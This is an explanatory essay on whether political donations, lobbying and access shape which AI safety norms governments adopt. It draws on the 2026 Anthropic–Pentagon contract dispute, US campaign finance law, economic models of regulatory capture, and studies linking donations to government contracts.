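# Do political spending and access decide which AI safety norms governments adopt?

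## What governments adopt, and how spending could decide it

An AI safety norm is a rule meant to prevent harm from AI, such as a ban on a particular use or a duty to test a model before release. Governments adopt some of these norms and reject others. The norms apply mainly to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and some of those companies and their executives spend money on politics. That spending, and the access to officials that can come with it, could decide which norms governments adopt, or governments may choose for other reasons, including what the norms require.

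In a February 2026 dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drop terms in its Pentagon contract that barred the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When the two sides failed to agree, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A few hours later, its rival OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, contained the same two limits, as the newsletter Understanding AI recounts in *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026).

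That sequence is consistent with money having decided the matter, but officials may instead have preferred OpenAI's politics or found its wording easier to accept. Understanding AI concludes that OpenAI's contract language does not appear to restrict the government meaningfully. If that is right, the two companies were not offering the same norm.

### Norms and the routes to adoption

Adoption happens when a government takes a norm into a contract, a law, an agency standard or an executive order. A promise on a developer's website does not count, since the developer can withdraw it. Nor does a summit communiqué: Chatham House, in *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), describes the declaration from the AI summit in Delhi as a set of non-binding aspirations. Each of the four routes already has its examples:

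- Contract: OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon rules out intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of US persons.
- Statute: the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems for social scoring, although the Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.
- Agency standard: the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its version of January 2023, requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapon systems before deployment.
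- Executive order: President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Money could influence statutes, executive orders and contracts at different points, because different people decide each one. A statute needs a majority of legislators, most of whom must raise funds for the next election, and their votes usually go on record. An executive order needs one signature. Contracts are negotiated by undersecretaries or procurement officers, who don't run for office, so a campaign contribution can affect the terms only if someone above them cares about the donor and passes the preference down. Contracts are also the hardest of the three to monitor from outside. Chatham House argues that contract negotiations, rather than legislatures or international forums,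 now settle the most consequential questions about how AI may be used.

One document can combine several routes. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main clauses of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. One is an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The contract also has usage restrictions, under which the customer agrees not to use a model for stated purposes. But the restriction on autonomous weapons applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so its force depends on what those rules already require. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in place at signing, so loosening them later would not weaken the restriction. Whether a government has adopted a norm can therefore depend on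 the wording of a single clause, and a count of adopted norms based on press releases will be unreliable.

Governments can also undo norms already adopted. A national law or order may override state laws on the same matter (pre-emption), and a company may spend as much to obtain pre-emption as to stop a new rule.

### Who may give, and through which channels

US law limits political money according to who gives it and who receives it. Companies and unions may not give their own funds to candidates for federal office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025). They may set up a political action committee (PAC), a legally separate fund that raises voluntary contributions and can give them to candidates. For 2025–26, most PACs may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election and an individual may give up to $3,500, according to *Contribution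 limits* by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules. The primary and the general election count separately, so one person can normally give a candidate $7,000 per cycle. Since a 2014 Supreme Court decision, there has been no limit on the total a person may give to all candidates combined.

Sums of that size are tiny compared with the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in a single funding round in February 2026. The larger channel opened in 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that companies and unions could spend their own funds on advertisements for or against a candidate. Two months later, an appeals court held that Congress could not cap contributions to groups that make only such independent expenditures. These groups, now known as super PACs, may raise and spend without limit, but they may not give to candidates or coordinate with them,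 and they must report their donors to the FEC.

The limits loosened again on 30 June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the caps on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The Court's reasoning matters more for AI policy than the result does. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court allows restrictions on campaign money only to prevent corruption or its appearance, and it defines corruption as a contribution in exchange for an official act. It rejected "undue influence" as a ground, so Congress may not limit a contribution merely because it earns the donor a friendlier hearing.

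Political scientists call a hearing of that kind access, meaning the chance to put a case to an official in person, whether or not it changes the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had access when he met Hegseth at the Pentagon in the week of the dispute, but he did not get his terms.

Political donors can avoid public disclosure by giving through nonprofits. Social welfare organisations, registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, may give to super PACs without publicly naming their own donors. If a company pays such a group and the group pays a super PAC, only the group's name appears in the super PAC's filing, as the Washington Examiner describes in *Democrats on track to lose their dark money ‘security blanket’*. A nonprofit that buys election advertisements itself must report the purchase, but according to the Congressional Research Service it has to name only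 donors who earmarked money for that purpose. Any study that matches donations to decisions therefore covers only the disclosed money, and nobody knows how much is undisclosed.

U.S. law does not cap spending on lobbying, meaning paid efforts to persuade officials, but does require disclosure. Under the U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company with its own lobbyists must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The guidance defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts covered officials more than once for a client and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. Covered officials include the president, White House staff, the top political appointees in each department, and generals and admirals, but not most career senior executives. Trying to win a new contract counts as lobbying, while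 technical talks required by an existing contract do not. A chief executive who calls an undersecretary a few times a year but otherwise runs the company need not be listed as a lobbyist.

*Contributions by Government contractors*, a section of the U.S. Code, also bars federal contractors, including AI developers that sell to the government, from contributing directly or indirectly to any party, committee or candidate for federal office. The ban starts when negotiations begin or when the agency sends out its request for proposals, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is complete or the talks end, whichever comes later. The FEC confirmed in *Federal government contractors (2024)* (2024) that the ban covers contributions to super PACs, but not contributions in state or local elections.

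The ban has two broad exceptions. A contractor may run a PAC that its employees fund, and its "stockholders, officers, or employees" may give from their personal assets, under the regulation on *Federal Contractors* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, as it stood on 9 July 2026. An executive may therefore give any sum to a super PAC while the executive's company negotiates with the Pentagon. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI states that it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, that it has no employee-funded PAC, and that staff who donate speak for themselves. A researcher who counts only company money would record zero for OpenAI, while one who counts executives' gifts would record one of the largest in the country. Neither choice is obviously right, because an executive may give for private reasons, but officials who read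 the filings know where the executive works.

Enforcement depends on the FEC, which needs four votes for any major decision. The Congressional Research Service reported in July 2025 that the commission had lacked them since the end of April. The law remained in force.

### Five explanations and their predictions

A government's decision to adopt a norm could have at least five explanations. More than one can apply to the same decision, but each should leave different evidence.

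| Explanation | How it would work | What we should observe if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Contributions or lobbying money sway officials, or help friendlier officials into office | Among companies that are otherwise alike, those that spend more get more of the terms they want; outcomes shift after the money arrives |
| Access without payment | Officials hear one side's case through meetings, former colleagues or personal ties | Well-connected companies get their terms even if they have given nothing; among equally connected companies, donors do no better |
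| Ideological agreement | Officials adopt norms that match views they already hold | Decisions follow officials' earlier statements, whether or not they received money; norms change when the officials change |
| Bargaining power | The side that can more easily walk away sets the terms | A government accepts a supplier's limits when it has no substitute, and refuses them when a rival stands ready |
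| Substance | Officials weigh what the norm requires, costs and prevents | The same wording gets the same answer whoever proposes it; a change of wording changes the answer |

The February dispute offers some evidence for every row of the table, so it cannot settle the question alone. Brockman's gift fits the first row. Katrina Mulligan, the OpenAI executive who played a key part in the talks, had spent a decade in national security work before she joined the company, which fits the second. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", which points to ideology. The Pentagon was drafting a contract with OpenAI while it negotiated with Anthropic, so it had an alternative if it turned Anthropic down. The two companies may also have worded their limits differently enough to explain the different answers they received.

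Some explanations are hard to separate even with good data. Suppose a super PAC helps elect a senator who has always opposed testing duties, and the senator then votes against one. The vote follows the senator's convictions, as the ideological explanation predicts, but the money may still have determined the outcome by putting that senator in office. Separating the two explanations requires an estimate of whether the senator would have won without the money. Spending and access also overlap, because a contribution may work by securing a meeting. Testing the second row therefore requires companies that gained access without contributing. Bargaining power and substance are hard to separate because a government with three willing suppliers can object to a clause that it would accept from a monopolist.

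Regulatory capture means regulation that the industry it governs has steered both towards its own interest and away from the public's. It has no row of its own in the table because it is a result that payment, access or shared belief could each produce. For example, a large developer might persuade an agency to require costly tests that the developer already runs and its smaller rivals cannot afford. If the tests prevent enough harm to justify their cost, the rule is not captured, even though the developer wanted it. If they prevent no harm and only keep rivals out, the rule is captured, even though it is strict. A donation in favour of a testing duty must meet the same criteria as a donation against one before anyone can credit it with the outcome.

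### Confounders

Companies tend to give to politicians who already like their position, so recipients may vote the company's way without the money having influenced them. Prior agreement is the obvious confounder here, meaning a third factor that could cause both the spending and the outcome. The most common mistake in this area is to conclude from such votes alone that the money changed how recipients voted.

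Comparing the votes of legislators who received money with the votes of those who didn't can be badly misleading. In an invented example, 50 of 100 legislators have always opposed a testing duty for AI models and the other 50 have always favoured it. A developer that dislikes the duty gives money to 40 opponents and, to maintain good relations, to 10 supporters. Everyone votes as they would have without the money. Of the 50 who received money, 40 (80 per cent) vote against the duty, compared with 10 (20 per cent) of the 50 who received none. The 60-point gap looks like a huge effect of the money, but the true effect is zero. The gap disappears if we compare opponents only with opponents and supporters only with supporters.

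That repair works here because the example supplies each legislator's prior view. With real officials, researchers have to infer those views from past votes or party, and they can get them wrong. Brockman's gift presents the same difficulty. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, he gave because he wanted to encourage government support for AI. Trump's administration was already promoting American AI abroad, so shared enthusiasm for the industry could explain both the gift and the contract.

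The bias can also run the other way. A company may direct its money at the officials most hostile to it, or raise its lobbying budget because a bill it fears is about to pass. Its spending will then be correlated with defeat, and a simple comparison will make the money look useless or even counterproductive, when it may have softened the bill.

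## Formal models of money buying policy

Comparing political contributions with votes can show only that the two are correlated. Economists have therefore modelled how an interest group might pay for a policy, why an official would accept, and what the price would be. They built the best-known models to explain tariffs, trucking rules and occupational licences, decades before anyone proposed mandatory testing of AI. The same reasoning applies to AI rules, because it requires only a company that stands to gain or lose from a rule and an official who wants something the company can supply.

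### Regulation as something an industry buys

The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry normally acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from a government's power to compel people, which companies lack: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, action against substitute products, and price-fixing. He expected industries to prefer control of entry to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. His example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year. Refiners would have gained as much from half that sum in cash, but only if they could have kept new refiners from sharing it.

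In Stigler's account, voters allow policies that favor an industry because finding out about any one policy costs them more than the policy does. The industry has far more at stake, so it gives the political party votes and resources in return. These resources include campaign contributions and the time an executive spends raising funds.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short and trucks competed hardest with trains. Three variables (trucks on farms, the length of rail hauls and road quality) accounted for half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, of when states began to license occupations, produced poor results that Stigler conceded were not robust. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article.

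In Stigler's theory, the largest firms do not always gain the most from regulation. The smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. An AI bill that exempts start-ups would fit that pattern.

Stigler said less about why industries rarely get everything they want. His colleague Sam Peltzman addressed this in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), which has a politician trade industry support against voters' anger. Suppose the politician sets a price p. Political support M falls as p rises, because customers resent it, and rises with the industry's profit π, because the industry rewards its friends. Support is greatest where the two effects balance:

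−M_p = M_π × π′(p)

The left side is the support that customers withdraw when the price rises slightly. The right side is the support that the industry adds in return for its extra profit. Both sides are positive, so a slightly higher price would still raise profit. The politician therefore gives the industry part of what it wants but sets the price below the one a monopolist would charge.

The same reasoning applies if p stands for the laxness of an AI safety norm. Companies gain as the norm gets laxer, and voters punish laxness only to the extent that they notice it. A serious accident would make them notice, and officials would then tighten the norm even if the companies' spending stayed the same.

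### Why a company might pay for strict rules

In Stigler's theory, industries want protection from competitors, and a safety rule can provide it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, named this idea in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. The name refers to laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could serve both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral argument.

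A hypothetical example shows when a company would act as the bootlegger. A testing requirement costs every AI developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, and 40 per cent for one with sales of $50 million. If smaller developers leave the market and the large one earns an extra $30 million a year from their former customers, it gains $10 million a year after paying for the tests. It would be rational for the large developer to spend up to that amount to get the rule adopted.

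According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later gave two examples of rules that burden small firms more than large ones: the US requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily, and the banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to exit. He accepted that such rules may still do more good than harm. Pollution regulation appears to hurt producers, but in an earlier comment Peltzman described an attempt to find hidden gains for them as intriguing. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that a rule can also exempt existing firms outright, which raises entrants' relative costs.

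A developer's support for strict rules is therefore weak evidence of its motives, and the details of the rules it supports are better evidence. A bootlegger would back a flat testing duty and resist one that grows with a developer's size, while a developer worried mainly about harm would have no reason to prefer the flat version. Donors with no stake in any AI company are closer to Yandle's Baptists, but their money can still help pass a rule that a bootlegger drafted.

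### "Protection for Sale"

None of these accounts gives a price. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, a working paper that reached its final form in 1994, supplied one. Their government chooses trade policy to maximise

G = C + aW

where C is the total of campaign contributions, W is the welfare of the whole public and a is the weight on welfare. If a = 1, the government values a dollar of public welfare as much as a dollar of contributions. If a = 50, it would need $50 in contributions to make up for each dollar that the public loses.

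Each organised group announces how much it would pay for every possible policy. The government then picks the policy that gives the highest G, and the groups pay what they promised for it. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2008), in *Is Protection Really for Sale?*, show how to find the price that one group faces. Call the policy that the government would choose without that group s₀. To get policy s instead, the group must leave the government no worse off, so it has to pay

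[aW(s₀) + other groups' payments at s₀] − [aW(s) + other groups' payments at s]

The group then seeks the policy that maximises its gain minus this price. Many different sets of offers would lead to the same policy, so Grossman and Helpman also assume that a group's offers rise and fall one for one with its gains. Under this assumption, the government behaves as if it were maximising aW plus the welfare of the organised groups. A dollar of welfare has weight a + 1 for organised groups and weight a for everyone else. Organised groups therefore count twice as much as everyone else when a = 1, and 2 per cent more when a = 50.

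Now let a government choose between a strict testing duty and a lax one, and suppose that only the side wanting the lax duty pays. The strict duty gives the government aW(strict), and the lax one gives it C + aW(lax). The lax duty wins when

C > a × [W(strict) − W(lax)]

that is, when the contribution exceeds a times the public's loss. The loss is a net figure, because W includes the paying company's own gain. A gift of $25 million, the size of Greg Brockman's gift to Trump's super PAC, could buy a public loss of up to $25 million if a = 1, but only $0.5 million if a = 50.

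A second bidder raises the price. If supporters of the strict duty would pay $10 million to keep it, the other side must offer $35 million instead of $25 million. If the other side still wins, the supporters pay nothing, so the records would not include the offer that cost their opponents an extra $10 million. Donors who want a duty stricter than the public interest warrants must likewise pay a times the loss it causes.

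Taken literally, the model describes American politics poorly. Its payments depend on the policy chosen, but the Supreme Court still treats a contribution in exchange for an official act as corruption, so donors would have to rely on hints and habit instead. The model also fits poorly with Brockman's gift, which he made months before the Pentagon signed with OpenAI. In a single round of the model, a gift already received gives the government no reason to favour the donor, so it could affect the decision only if officials hoped for more.

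Song (2008), in *Protection for Sale: Agenda-setting and Ratification in the Presence of Lobbying*, objects that the model gives lobbies full power to set the agenda, has them quote a payment for every conceivable policy, and leaves out the legislature. Gawande, Pinto and Pinto (2024) add that representatives of separate districts, not a single planner, make US trade policy. These objections weigh more against applying the model to statutes than to executive orders, which one person decides.

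### Estimating the weight on welfare

Everything in the worked example depends on a. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, estimated it from the pattern of US trade barriers in 1983. They used the model's formula for the tariff t that an industry should receive:

t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (a + α)] × (z / e)

I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 otherwise, and α is the share of the population that belongs to some lobby. z is the ratio of domestic output to imports, and e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises. For an industry with a lobby, z equal to e, and half the population in lobbies, the formula gives a tariff of 50 per cent if a = 1 and about 1 per cent if a = 49. A country with low trade barriers will therefore appear to have a high a, meaning a government that cares a great deal about welfare.

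Goldberg and Maggi counted an industry as organised if its PAC contributions exceeded a threshold, and they measured protection by how much of its trade was subject to barriers other than tariffs. Industries with and without lobbies differed as the model predicts. Within the organised group, though, they found only weak support for the prediction that protection rises as imports become less important. They estimated that the government puts a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, so a, the ratio of the two, is about 49. Their margin of error for the welfare weight, 0.97 to 0.99, corresponds to a wide range for a, from 32 to 99. Over that range, a $25 million gift would get the government to accept a public loss of between about $250,000 and $770,000. They could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare.

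Gawande and Krishna (2003), in *The Political Economy of Trade Policy*, found the evidence for political influence on trade convincing but noted unresolved puzzles. Later work made the value of a look much less certain. Imai and colleagues point out that Goldberg and Maggi used contributions only to sort industries into organised and unorganised, so the sums paid had no direct effect on the estimate. The only study they knew of that used the sums directly, by Kee and co-authors (2005), compared foreign lobbying for tariff-free access with the tariff revenue that the United States gave up. The government appeared to value contributions five times as much as welfare, which makes a = 0.2. At that value, $25 million in contributions could buy a policy that costs the public up to $125 million, about 250 times as much as at a = 50.

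The sorting of industries into organised and unorganised is also open to dispute. The model itself implies that an organised industry facing heavy imports may give very little, so a contribution threshold will wrongly count it as unorganised. Imai and colleagues argue that estimates based on corrected sorting would no longer support the model. They also cite a study in which European Union tariffs fitted the model even though the law there prohibits contributions to the tariff board, so either the industries paid secretly or the fit was spurious.

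In a separate paper, Krishna and her co-authors simulated a world in which nobody buys policy. The government limits imports whenever they surge, but only organised industries manage to apply for the limits. The standard method, applied to the simulated data, produced estimates close to the published ones. The trade evidence therefore shows that organised industries fare differently from unorganised ones, but the difference could reflect either payment or just the ability to apply.

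Governments probably also differ in how much they care about welfare, as Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga found when they compared countries. Nothing shows that a value estimated from non-tariff barriers in 1983 applies to a decision about AI today.

Economists can calculate roughly what a tariff costs consumers, but the harm from a lax AI testing duty is harder to estimate because it depends on the probability of accidents that may never have happened before. Officials can act only on the harm they expect, so even one who puts a high weight on public welfare (a = 50) will grant a lax duty without any contribution if they believe it would do the public no harm.

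### Why there is so little money in politics

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on contributions if contributions buy policies worth billions. If the returns were that high, more companies would give until the returns fell. A high weight on public welfare (a) makes the puzzle harder. At a = 49, a policy that costs the public $1 billion would require contributions of $49 billion, and no industry gives close to that. Either governments care much less about welfare than Goldberg and Maggi estimated, or contributions mostly serve some purpose other than buying policy.

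Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (2002), take the second view. They treat giving as a form of political participation and consumption that rises with income, and report that contributions have not grown as a share of the economy in over a century. Only one in four of the earlier studies they reviewed supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. Their account explains individual donors better than companies, which have no political convictions of their own, and they end by asking why organised interests give at all. A donor's motive also doesn't determine the gift's effect, since an official may return the favour even when an executive gives out of conviction.

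Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, argue that most of the money's influence comes from sums that groups never spend. Suppose a super PAC tells candidates it will spend $10 million against anyone who backs a testing duty if their opponent rejects it. Rejecting the duty spares a candidate the advertisements if the opponent also rejects it, and brings $10 million in help if the opponent backs it. Both candidates therefore reject the duty, and the super PAC spends nothing. An earlier version, *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (2004), likens this to a prisoner's dilemma and predicts it in sufficiently close races.

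Under the theory, a group should give to only one side of a race, and narrow interests should give mostly to candidates who are going to win easily. But spending would be low both if threats work perfectly and if money has no influence. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether candidates change position when a group announces its budget, before it buys any advertisements.

A third possible answer to Tullock is that contributions buy access. If a contribution buys a meeting, its price depends on how scarce the official's time is, not on how much the policy is worth, so a few thousand dollars may be enough even when billions are at stake. Imai and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to "Protection for Sale". It does not explain what happens in the meeting, where the company can offer arguments and information.

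### Lobbying as evidence and as help

An official has good reason to distrust a company's information. Suppose a testing requirement would cost a developer either $10 million or $100 million, and only the developer knows which. The official wants the requirement only if it costs less than $50 million. If making either claim costs nothing, the developer will say $100 million in both cases, and the official will learn nothing.

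Jan Potters and Frans van Winden showed in *Lobbying and Asymmetric Information* (1992) how the expense of lobbying can make a lobbyist's message credible. If a lobbying campaign costs $15 million, a developer facing a $10 million duty will not pay for it, but one facing a $100 million duty will. The official can therefore infer from the campaign's existence that the duty would cost $100 million, whatever the lobbyists say, and drops it. If the campaign costs only $5 million, both kinds of developer will pay for it, and the official learns nothing. In the first case, spending changes the outcome by informing the official, who then chooses the policy that a well-informed official would have chosen. Data on spending and outcomes would show the same pattern if the developer had bought the decision.

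Officials can also check what they are told by asking for records that are hard to fake, such as safety test logs, and treating a refusal as a bad sign, although this works only if they know which records should exist. Or they can listen to groups with opposing interests, which have a reason to expose each other's errors.

Lobbyists spend much of their time with officials who already agree with them, although this reasoning implies that they should concentrate on undecided ones. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explained this in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). In their model, a legislator cares about many issues but has limited time and staff, and a lobbyist supplies research, draft text and political intelligence. This help works like a grant for one purpose, because it reduces the time and staff the legislator needs to make progress on the lobbyist's issue without changing what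 the legislator wants.

Suppose a senator's office has 40 hours a month for AI, and preparing one workable amendment takes all of them. A lobbyist who brings a draft and a cost estimate cuts the work to 10 hours, so the office can now prepare four. An office that opposes the lobbyist's aims has no use for the draft. Lobbying of this kind therefore hardly changes votes, which fits the weak link between money and votes that Ansolabehere and colleagues reported, but it lets allies get more done. The side with more lobbyists gains influence without persuading or paying anyone. This works the same way for a nonprofit that drafts a testing bill for a sympathetic senator as for a developer that drafts an exemption.

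### When companies know more than officials

AI developers know much more about their models than regulators do. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists safety tasks for which only the developer of an advanced model could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security flaws and monitoring use for illicit requests. Officials who write rules on these tasks depend on the companies for many of the facts. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that agencies without expertise turn to the industry for guidance, so the largest technology companies end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather leave AI to general law, such as liability for harm and fraud, but judges are no more expert than regulators and would hear from many of the same company specialists.

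In Peltzman's model, voters who cannot follow a technical debate punish lax rules less, so officials can be expected to favour companies in quiet periods and turn against them after a visible accident. Yandle's "bootleggers", companies that profit from rules others support on moral grounds, benefit more directly from technical complexity, because officials may be unable to tell whether a test a developer proposes prevents harm or only keeps out smaller rivals.

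In "Protection for Sale", a company can secure a lax rule with a smaller contribution if it persuades officials that the rule would do less harm. With a = 50, lowering their estimate of the public's loss from $10 million to $1 million cuts the contribution needed from $500 million to $50 million. A convincing technical report could therefore be worth more to the company than any gift it would consider making. The model also implies that a government whose own testers can estimate the loss is harder to buy at any value of a.

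Threats of election spending do not depend on one side knowing more than the other. They should affect public votes shortly before elections, but not the wording of contracts that unelected officials negotiate, unless an elected superior intervenes.

If lobbying works by informing officials, they should discount what developers say in their own favour and give more weight to admissions against their interest, such as a developer's report of a danger in its own model. Disagreement between developers should also help officials, since each can check the other's technical claims. If lobbying instead works by helping allied legislators write policy, its effect should grow with the difficulty of the subject, because few congressional offices can draft a testing standard without assistance. Researchers should then find the influence of company money more often in the text of allies' bills, where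 a clause may match a lobbyist's draft, than in votes.

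## Campaign contributions and government contracts

Government contracts allow a more direct test of whether money buys policy than tariffs or legislators' votes do. A tariff or a vote usually helps a whole industry, so it is hard to tell which donor an official meant to reward, while a contract pays a recorded sum to one named company. Legislators also tend to have weaker convictions about who should build a road than about how strictly to regulate banks, so shared ideology is less likely to explain a link between donations and contracts. Contracts bear on AI safety norms because usage restrictions are contract terms, and several researchers have asked whether donors get better terms as well as more work.

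### Donors win more contracts

The political scientist Christopher Witko reported in 2011 that companies that gave to US federal campaigns won more federal contracts. Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2023), in *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting*, repeated the test using the total value of each company's contracts instead of the number. They matched contracts from 2004 to 2015 to campaign gifts from contractors' employees, then compared each company's contract revenue in the two-year congressional terms when its employees gave with its revenue in the terms when they didn't.

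Companies earned more from government contracts in the terms when they made campaign contributions. The estimated difference is 4.6 on a logarithmic scale, or about a hundredfold, which is implausibly large as a return on giving. It more probably reflects the gap between terms in which a company won something and terms in which it won nothing. Companies may also start giving because they are preparing to bid for federal work, in which case the prospect of contracts would explain the contributions.

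The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave researchers a surge in demand that no contractor had planned for. US defence contracts rose from $170 billion in fiscal year 2002 to $212 billion in 2003. Ağca and Igan (2023), in *The Lion's Share*, asked who received the extra money, and found that companies that lobbied got about a third more in defence contracts than companies that didn't. In an article for ProMarket, Ağca and Igan break down the growth by three kinds of tie to the government:

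| Tie to the government | Growth in defence contracts, companies with the tie | Growth, companies without it | Gap if both started level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 47% | 11% | 32% |
| Campaign contributions | 40% | 12% | 25% |
| Board member with Pentagon connections | 55% | 14% | 36% |

The largest gap is for board connections, which require no political payment. These were directors who had worked at the Pentagon or in the armed forces, or who had sat on other boards with people who had. The pattern therefore fits access without payment at least as well as it fits spending. The three gaps probably overlap, since a company that hires lobbyists can also afford to contribute to campaigns and recruit former officials, so adding them up would count some of the same difference more than once.

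Ağca and Igan found that lobbying was associated with larger contracts mainly among companies that were smaller or performed worse, and where contracts received less scrutiny. This weakens the explanation that well-connected companies win larger contracts because they are more capable, for example at expanding production quickly in wartime. Another possible explanation is that lobbyists know the procurement process well and help clients write better bids. *The Lion's Share* (2022), the working-paper version of the study, states that the data do not allow a causal link to be identified.

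### The close-election design

Suppose two similar construction companies each back a candidate for parliament. One candidate wins by 40 votes and the other loses by 40. Bad weather could have reversed either result, so chance decided which company had backed a winner. Across many such pairs, companies that backed winners should be similar in size and politics to those that backed losers. If the winners' backers then receive more contracts, those traits are unlikely to be the reason. This is the close-election design, which statisticians call regression discontinuity.

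Let M be a candidate's margin, positive for a win and negative for a loss. Let Y(1) be the contracts that the candidate's donors would receive after a win, and Y(0) what they would receive after a loss. The design estimates

effect = E[Y(1) | M = 0] − E[Y(0) | M = 0]

where E stands for an average and "| M = 0" for candidates right at the dividing line. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one candidate. Researchers therefore fit one line to the donors of winners and another to the donors of losers, extend both to a margin of zero, and measure the gap. If the winners' line arrives at $300,000 and the losers' line at $200,000, a victory is worth $100,000 to a donor.

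Researchers can test the assumption that chance decides close races. Vote margins should not cluster just above zero, because clustering would suggest that someone manipulated the count. Donors to narrow winners and narrow losers should have had similar contracts before the election. Contracts should not jump at a false cutoff, such as a margin of 7,500 votes.

Even when it passes these tests, the design measures the effect of a donor's candidate winning, not the effect of the donation. A politician's friends are likely to donate, and the politician may steer work to them that they would have received anyway. The gap can also include punishment of the loser's donors, who in a two-way race backed the new officeholder's opponent. The estimate describes candidates in close races, who may behave differently from those with safe seats.

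### Brazil: large returns for some donors

Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson (2014), in *The Spoils of Victory*, applied the design to Brazil's 2006 election for the Chamber of Deputies. At the time, companies could give candidates up to 2 per cent of their gross annual revenue, and they supplied 55 per cent of the money these candidates raised. The data cover 7,375 companies that gave to 1,504 candidates. Voters choose individuals, but parties or coalitions win the seats, so Boas and colleagues measured each candidate's margin against the last winner or first loser on the same list. They added up federal payments to the donors from January 2008 to September 2010, leaving out 2007 because the previous congress had written that year's budget.

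When a candidate from the ruling Workers' Party won, public-works companies that had donated to the candidate received an additional 138,601 to 346,267 reais per donor (about $74,000 to $185,000) in government contracts, or 14 to 39 times the average donation. There was no detectable gain for public-works donors when the winner came from a party allied with the government, or for corporate donors as a whole.

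The range is wide because the evidence is limited. The estimates for the Workers' Party rest on only 45 to 112 candidates, depending on the method, and under one of the three methods the gap between ruling-party and allied donors could be due to chance. The multiples refer to revenue, not profit. If a builder kept 10 per cent of a contract as profit, revenue of 14 times the gift would yield profit of 1.4 times the gift. That would still be a good return, and most of these companies were small enough for the contracts to matter.

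Boas and colleagues also tested whether the donation itself mattered. Companies that had given only to other candidates did not gain from a narrow victory, which suggests that the tie between company and candidate matters, but friendship could still explain both the donation and the contract. Their evidence on how the favours were delivered is more informative. An allied party ran the transport ministry, but the Workers' Party had put one of its own members in charge of highways there. In that ministry, too, the estimates were positive for donors to the Workers' Party and slightly negative for donors to its allies, although they were less precise than those for all contracts. Control of a mid-level post seems to have mattered more than control of the ministry.

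Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto (2026), in *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections*, applied the design to Brazilian mayors and included connections that involve no gift. They studied the 2008 and 2012 elections, before Brazil banned corporate donations in 2015. A donor was 37 per cent more likely to obtain municipal contracts if its candidate narrowly won than if the candidate lost. The figure was 38 per cent for companies that had sold the campaign goods or services, such as leaflets or fuel, and 20 per cent for companies whose owners merely belonged to a party in the winning coalition. The gains were largest two to three years after the election and faded as the next one approached.

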